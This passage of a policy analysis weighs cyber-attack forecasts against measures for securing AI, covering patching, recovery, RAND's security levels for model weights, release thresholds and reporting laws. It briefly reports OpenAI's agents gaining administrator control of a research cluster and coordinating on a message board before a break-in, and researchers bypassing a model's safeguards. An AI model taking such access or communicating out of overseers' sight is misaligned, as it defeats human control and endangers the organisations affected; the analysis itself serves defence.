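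It would also help to know how often attackers get into organisations that follow the NCSC's advice. If those organisations have few break-ins even as attackers get better models, the optimists are right about what matters most. If break-ins through zero-days rise steadily at organisations that patch quickly and watch their networks, that would support the pessimists. For now, the optimists have the better case for browsers and large cloud companies, while the pessimists have the better case for volunteer-run software and equipment that nobody updates.

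### When haste causes the outage

Hurried patching can cause outages, as officials think it did at the National Security Agency in November. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and technicians had to repair many by hand.

Faster attackers make it more sensible to risk installing a patch without testing it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an untested patch has a 0.5% chance of causing a $10 million outage, and a week of testing cuts the chance to 0.1%. Testing then saves $40,000 on average. If there is a 0.1% chance that attackers do $10 million of damage during that week, waiting costs $10,000 on average, and the company should test. If AI raises that chance to 1%, waiting costs $100,000, and the company should install the patch immediately.

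It can avoid much of this dilemma by patching 1% of its machines first and the rest a few hours later if nothing breaks. That works less well for operational technology, because a water company may have only one controller of a given kind.

### Backups, manual work and insurance

Organisations can also limit the damage by recovering quickly, whatever method the attacker used. Suppose a company has a 10% chance each year of an attack that stops its business for 30 days, at a cost of $2 million a day. Its expected loss is $6 million a year. Cutting the stoppage to 10 days would reduce that to $2 million, the same effect as cutting the chance of an attack by two thirds.

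Backups help only if the attacker cannot reach them, so at least one copy should be offline. Restoring data from them takes longer than many managers expect. When ransomware hit Ireland's health service in May 2021, the criminals handed over the decryption key within a week, without payment, but the service still needed about four months to recover all its servers. Rehearsals would reveal some of these delays in advance. Rehearsing matters more when recovery firms are turning victims away, as Sygnia did in October.

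Companies can keep operating by hand while they restore their systems after an attack. The Norwegian aluminium maker Norsk Hydro refused to pay a ransom in 2019, ran many of its plants manually and restored its systems from backups. The attack still cost it around $70 million. A company that has replaced its experienced staff with software or AI agents may no longer have this option. Backups and manual work also can't undo the theft of data.

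Insurance covers some of the losses but does not get equipment running again. It is least dependable for the largest attacks, which can produce thousands of claims at once. After NotPetya, the drug maker Merck claimed $1.4 billion, but its insurers argued that an exclusion for acts of war applied. Merck won in court and the parties settled in 2024, more than six years after the attack. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required its insurers to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function.

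Governments may then have to step in. Jaguar Land Rover reportedly had no cyber insurance when it was attacked, and the British government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to help the company support its suppliers.

### Japan and South Korea respond

After the autumn's attacks, Japan set aside ¥10 billion (about $63 million) for cyber defence, according to Attar and Habib. That is about 50 cents per resident, and less than the value of the free model use Anthropic promised Glasswing's members. Japan had already passed a law in 2025 that lets the authorities monitor some foreign internet traffic and disable servers used in attacks. The law is planned to take full effect in 2027.

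South Korea's government has introduced a bill that would require companies to have an executive-level security chief and would fine those that suffer repeated breaches. An executive is better placed to insist on replacing old systems or paying for overnight monitoring, which would address two of the gaps that regulators found at financial companies. Fines give companies a reason to spend more on prevention, but also a reason to keep quiet about a breach. South Korea's privacy regulator already fined the mobile operator SK Telecom about 135 billion won (roughly $97 million) in 2025 over a leak that affected some 23 million customers.

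Both countries also have agreements with OpenAI that give vetted defenders access to its models for security work. Attar and Habib consider the two governments' measures useful but too small, and object that they don't help the volunteers who maintain open-source code. A Korean bank that appoints a security chief may still have to wait for an unpaid programmer in another country to write a patch.

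## What should the forecasts change in how AI is secured?

Forecasters disagree by a factor of ten, but many protections for AI models are cheap enough to be worth buying at either end of that range. The disagreement matters most for expensive measures, such as building a data centre from which even a foreign intelligence service could not steal a model. Most of the forecasts don't cover attacks on AI systems, so the people who secure those systems need other evidence.

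### From a probability to a decision

A forecast can supply one of the three numbers in an expected-loss calculation:

expected loss = chance of a serious attempt × chance that it succeeds × harm if it does

As a hypothetical example, suppose an AI developer estimates a 30% chance that a capable group will try to steal its best model this year. An attempt would have a 50% chance of success against the developer's current protection and a 10% chance against stronger protection. A theft would cause $20 billion of harm to everyone affected, taken together.

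Present protection: 30% × 50% × $20 billion = $3 billion a year

Stronger protection: 30% × 10% × $20 billion = $600 million a year

The stronger protection prevents $2.4 billion of expected harm a year. If the chance of an attempt is only 3%, it prevents $240 million. Whether that difference matters depends on the price:

| Yearly cost of the stronger protection | Worth buying if the chance of an attempt is above | At 3% | At 30% |
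|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 1.25% | Yes | Yes |
| $1 billion | 12.5% | No | Yes |
| $5 billion | 62.5% | No | No |

The break-even chance in the second column is the cost divided by $8 billion (the harm multiplied by the 40-point drop in the attacker's chance of success). A disagreement between forecasters changes the decision only if the break-even chance lies between their estimates, so it makes sense to calculate the break-even chance first. Forecasters may find it easier to say whether the true chance is above or below 12.5% than to agree on a figure.

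The decision also depends on who suffers the harm. If the developer itself would lose only $2 billion of the $20 billion, the stronger protection would save it just $240 million a year, even at a 30% chance of an attempt. It would turn down the $1 billion measure, as it would if it believed the 3% forecast. A better forecast would not solve this problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) reports that about 50 experts discussed it at a roundtable in July 2025. They noted that companies pay for security while the benefits are spread widely, and suggested liability rules, insurance and government purchasing standards as remedies.

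### Will AI systems be the target?

A high chance of large cyber attacks doesn't mean that AI systems will be the target. An attacker who uses AI to shut down a port doesn't need to attack an AI company. If there is a 3% chance of a very large attack in a given year, and one in 20 such attacks is aimed at an AI system, the chance of a very large attack on an AI system that year is only 0.15%.

A low forecast for major attacks is also no reason to think that a model's weights are safe. A spy who copies the weights wants nobody to notice, so the theft causes no outage and might never appear in a count of major attacks.

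One forecast deals directly with theft. In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, Dean (2025) imagines China stealing the leading American company's best model in early 2027. He also polled security professionals at workshops on whether a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. He reports a strong consensus that one would, which he takes as a sign that defences are far too weak to stop a state. However, people who attend workshops on AI security are probably more worried than most of their profession, and including a theft in a scenario does not establish how likely it is.

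| Forecast | Would an attack on an AI system count? |
|---|---|
| Dean | Yes, theft of weights or research secrets |
| Metaculus, 11% before 2028 | Yes, but only if it causes a significant US blackout |
| Bridgewater, one in three within a year | Yes, if it destabilises the economy, but so would many other attacks |
| Forecasting Research Institute (LEAP), 62% by 2050 | Probably, if the AI then causes the deaths or damage; theft alone would not |
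| Saeri and colleagues, 21% by late 2030 | Unclear, since the category concerns AI-enabled weapons and attacks, whatever the target |
| NCSC, "highly likely" by 2028 | No, it concerns old technology in British infrastructure |
| GovAI's worm study | Only if AI companies' computers are among those infected |

The case for protecting AI systems therefore depends more on what attackers have already done, such as stealing access keys and tampering with shared software, and on how much a stolen model would be worth to them.

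### Security levels for model weights

RAND (2024) defined five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights*, after interviews with just over 30 specialists. Each level describes the strongest attacker that a developer's defences can probably stop. The budgets in this table are from Dean's summary of the levels:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Attacker's budget | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
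| SL1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 | Days |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Up to $10,000 | Weeks |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Up to $1 million | Months |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Up to $10 million | A year |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to $1 billion | Years |

At SL2, a developer keeps the weights only on servers and tracks every copy. At SL3, employees can use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, because the attacker may be one of them. SL4 adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave. At SL5, the stored weights are on a network with no outside connection. RAND also calls for two independent layers of protection at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, since a strong attacker will probably get through some of them.

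The limit on outgoing data is effective because the files are so large. A one-terabyte model takes about 2.2 hours to copy at one gigabit per second. At one megabit per second it would take:

8,000 gigabits ÷ 0.001 gigabits per second = 8 million seconds ≈ 93 days

That would give the security team three months to notice. Some of RAND's specialists thought such limits would hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought they would cripple it without stopping thieves. The specialists agreed much more about confidential computing, in which the chips protect the weights even while the weights are in use. They saw it as the natural next step, though it was not ready for everyday use in 2024.

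Experts largely agreed on what security levels SL1 and SL2 require, but not on the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought nothing would stop the most capable states. RAND concluded in 2024 that no developer could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

### Where developers stand

Developers don't publish their security levels, so outsiders have to estimate them. Dean put OpenAI and Anthropic at SL2 at the end of 2024, mainly because so many employees could work with the weights, and thought Google might be at SL3. Participants in the July 2025 roundtable said that security at many developers was closer to a university's or a start-up's than to the level national secrets require. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimates that most frontier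 developers are between SL2 and SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4.

None of these estimates puts any developer at SL5, and more recent evidence suggests that SL3 is generous for the industry as a whole. The 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that a series of mistakes at Anthropic over three months showed a low standard of basic security. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents gained administrator control of one of its research clusters. Neither case proves that an outsider could have taken a frontier model's weights.

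### Better hacking models make theft easier and more harmful

AI has also changed what an attacker can do with a given budget. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run on AISI's Zero Energy network cost $168, which an SL1 amateur could afford. An AI company would be harder to attack than that test network, but defences that could stop a $10,000 attacker in 2024 may not stop one now. A developer whose defences stay the same could therefore fall to a lower security level.

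A stolen model also does more harm if it is better at hacking. As a made-up example, suppose a new generation of models doubles a thief's chance of success from 20% to 40% and doubles the harm from a theft from $10 billion to $20 billion. The expected loss per attempt would rise fourfold, from $2 billion to $8 billion. The more valuable model may also attract more thieves.

Developers have one advantage, since they get each new model before anyone else and can use it to find flaws in their own networks. A model needs the most protection when it is new, including before its release, because a stolen model loses value as open-weight models catch up.

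Protecting the weights doesn't protect the research behind them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the five levels to the techniques that make AI training more efficient. From 2012 to 2023, such techniques halved the computing needed to reach a given performance about every eight months. A researcher can reveal one in a conversation or a conference talk, which limits on outgoing data can't prevent. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing the knowledge so that few people know everything, but acknowledge that this makes research harder.

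Both the low and high forecasts support the SL2 measures and most of SL3, which cost little compared with training a frontier model. The case for SL4 and SL5 depends much more on how likely a state is to make a determined attempt, which the forecasts of large attacks don't estimate. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave each organisation to weigh the costs and benefits.

The most expensive measures also take the longest. A developer that wants SL5 in 2029 may have to design the building now, so it needs a forecast for 2029 rather than for next year. It can postpone part of the decision by designing a new data centre that can be isolated later. This should cost much less than isolating it immediately or rebuilding it afterwards, and could be worthwhile even if the developer thinks it will probably never need SL5.

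### When is a model too dangerous to release?

Many developers have published capability thresholds, which are descriptions of abilities that would require extra safeguards. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, compared those in force in January 2026. They included:

| Developer | A model crosses the cyber threshold if it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI ("High") | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities |
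| Anthropic | Can significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| Google | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Amazon | Lets a moderately skilled person find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation |
| Meta (one of three) | Takes over a fully patched, well-protected company network by itself |
| Magic (one of several tests) | Cuts an expert's cost of finding zero-days or breaking critical infrastructure at least tenfold |

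A model that crosses a threshold can still be released. OpenAI rated both Astra models "Critical", its highest level, and still released GPT-6.2 Astra. Its framework requires safeguards before release for models rated High, and also during development for models rated Critical. The break-in at Hugging Face shows why safeguards during development matter, since a model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage.

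Jackson and colleagues criticise the vague wording of many thresholds. Reasonable people could disagree about whether a model "significantly" enhances an attack. The thresholds are also yes-or-no tests, so a model just below the line counts as safe and one just above it as dangerous.

Many developers also compare a new model only with existing AI. Suppose each of ten successive models raises cybercrime by 10% over the one before, and the threshold is a 20% rise. No model crosses the threshold, but cybercrime ends up about 2.6 times as high (1.1^10). Developers would see this cumulative increase if they compared each model with a world without AI.

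### A 20% rise that nobody could see

Some developers define catastrophic harm in dollars, and $100 billion is a common threshold. GovAI estimates that a 20% rise in worldwide cybercrime would pass it. A 2% rise would pass a $10 billion threshold, and a 0.2% rise would pass a $1 billion threshold. AI could cause rises like these just by making ordinary fraud and hacking more efficient, but estimates of total cybercrime are far too uncertain for anyone to detect such increases.

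The percentage increase in cybercrime costs that would matter is just as uncertain. If cybercrime costs $100 billion a year, the low end of GovAI's range, costs would have to double to reach the threshold of a $100 billion increase. If it costs $1 trillion, the high end, a 10% increase would be enough.

It is also unclear whether such a rise should count, because most developers' policies are about single disasters and this harm would consist of millions of small crimes. Lukosiute and colleagues point out that the EU's code of practice for AI developers lists "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks" as a risk without requiring a single catastrophic event.

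A developer that waits for damage from AI-enabled crime to show up in the statistics would act too late. Lukosiute and colleagues suggest tracking a representative set of crimes instead. Researchers would look for AI-written code in malicious software, follow what criminals say about AI in their forums, and check whether fraud gangs are hiring fewer people. A permanent panel of experts would then judge whether AI had raised the damage from any type of crime by, say, 20%. The result would still depend on expert judgement, but the experts would be judging evidence that could change within months.

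### Thresholds with probabilities

Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, propose replacing yes-or-no tests with probabilities. They would use Bayesian networks, as SaferAI did in its risk models, to combine test results, reports of real attacks and expert judgement. They illustrate the method with phishing but don't propose a specific threshold.

Suppose, for example, that a developer will release a model without extra safeguards only if the chance that it adds $10 billion of damage in a year is below 1%. The developer's first estimate is 0.5%. The model then takes over a difficult test network, a result four times as likely if the model is that dangerous as if it is not. Multiplying the odds by four raises the estimate to about 2%, so the developer has to add safeguards. Under a yes-or-no test that required the model to take over two networks, the same result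 might have changed nothing.

This approach makes disagreements visible, because a critic can ask why the developer chose 0.5% or four. But it also makes the result easier to manipulate. Someone under pressure to release the model could choose 0.2% instead, and the result would be below 1%. A capability test like Zero Energy is cruder, but outsiders can run it.

The two could work together if a test result automatically triggered a review, in which reviewers would estimate the probability and publish their assumptions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) similarly recommends that Anthropic set quantitative thresholds tied to risk. It also urges the company to restore the pause commitments it weakened in the third version of its safety policy.

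Developers need a more precise estimate of the probability of serious harm when they can't reverse a release. A company can withdraw a closed model within hours, so it can act on a rough estimate and correct a mistake, though it can't undo attacks that have already happened. It can't recall open weights, so the difference between a 3% and a 30% chance of serious harm may well decide whether to publish them. Giving defenders a few months of early access is also more valuable for open weights than for a closed model.

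### The US restricts two models

In the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey that closed on 10 June 2026, the median expert gave a 25% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2028, a 50% chance by 2030 and a 75% chance by 2034. Those who expected a restriction early pointed to new EU powers that would start in August 2026. Those who expected it later thought companies would hold back dangerous models voluntarily, so governments wouldn't need to act.

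Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was only for selected defenders. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality at short notice, so it shut both models down for everyone. This didn't count for LEAP's question, because the models had already been out for three days.

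The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the method was narrow and the flaws were minor. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from a Chinese developer, found the same flaws in later tests.

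If that is right, the restriction had almost no effect on what attackers could do with this method. It would then have reduced expected losses very little, however likely an attack was, because it barely changed attackers' chance of success. But Anthropic had a strong interest in getting its models back. The government's letter didn't explain its concern in detail, and officials may have worried about what else people could do by getting past the safeguards. Comparing each model with its rivals, as Anthropic did, can also hide a gradual increase in risk across all of them.

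The government allowed selected American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models four days later. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the decision (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time, but that also stops harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models and began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for how serious such bypasses are. The scale's first criterion is how much a bypass adds to what existing tools can do.

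The order's legal basis was also unusual. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or code, as controlled technology. The department had long advised companies that using software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests the department may have lacked that power. One of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn the order.

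OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners first, at the government's request. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* describes this as a government decision to restrict access. *AISN #77* reports that the public release of GPT-5.6 Sol followed about two weeks after OpenAI's announcement. If a request counts as a restriction, an event that LEAP's median expert gave a 25% chance of happening by 2028 happened within weeks of the survey. The Forecasting Research Institute had not decided whether it counted when it published its write-up.

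### What developers have to report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers must also publish how they assess catastrophic risks, which include a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour limit for reporting safety incidents. Companies that follow the EU's code of practice must report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of model weights, within five days.

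The California law counts the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. A spy could therefore steal a developer's best model, and the developer would have no duty to report it under that rule. The EU code covers such a theft.

Reporting is worth requiring whether the forecast is low or high, because the burden is small compared with the harm at stake. It would also improve the forecasts, because nobody outside the companies knows how often attackers try to steal weights. To do that, the laws would have to cover serious failed attempts as well as successful ones. Companies could perhaps report in confidence so that they don't reveal their weak points.

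### Should governments be able to stop training?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes a general pause but proposed much stronger rules for frontier developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Developers would have to assess risks, allow outside testing and accept evaluators inside their companies. The government could block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

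David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape their own rules to suit themselves, according to Axios in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Anthropic can afford evaluators and months of testing more easily than a small competitor, and the heads of several other leading AI companies had backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown. But rules that apply only to the most capable models would mostly burden the leading companies. The companies' interest in the outcome is a reason to check the plan's details, such as which developers it covers and who pays the evaluators, but it doesn't show that the plan would fail.

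The cyber forecasts support outside testing and independent evaluators better than some other parts of the plan. These measures make sense even if the chance of a very large attack is only a few per cent a year, because they cost little next to a frontier developer's budget. OpenAI's staff saw agents using a message board weeks before the attack on Hugging Face and let the tests continue. An independent evaluator with the power to raise the alarm might have stopped the tests.

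A waiting period and a power to block training could have far larger downsides, so the probability matters more in deciding whether to adopt them. Their effects also depend on what other countries do. If only American developers waited 90 days, they could lose roughly half of their four-to-seven-month lead over open-weight models, many of which are Chinese, and defenders would have less time to fix flaws. If Chinese developers waited too, the lead would stay the same and defenders everywhere would gain three months.
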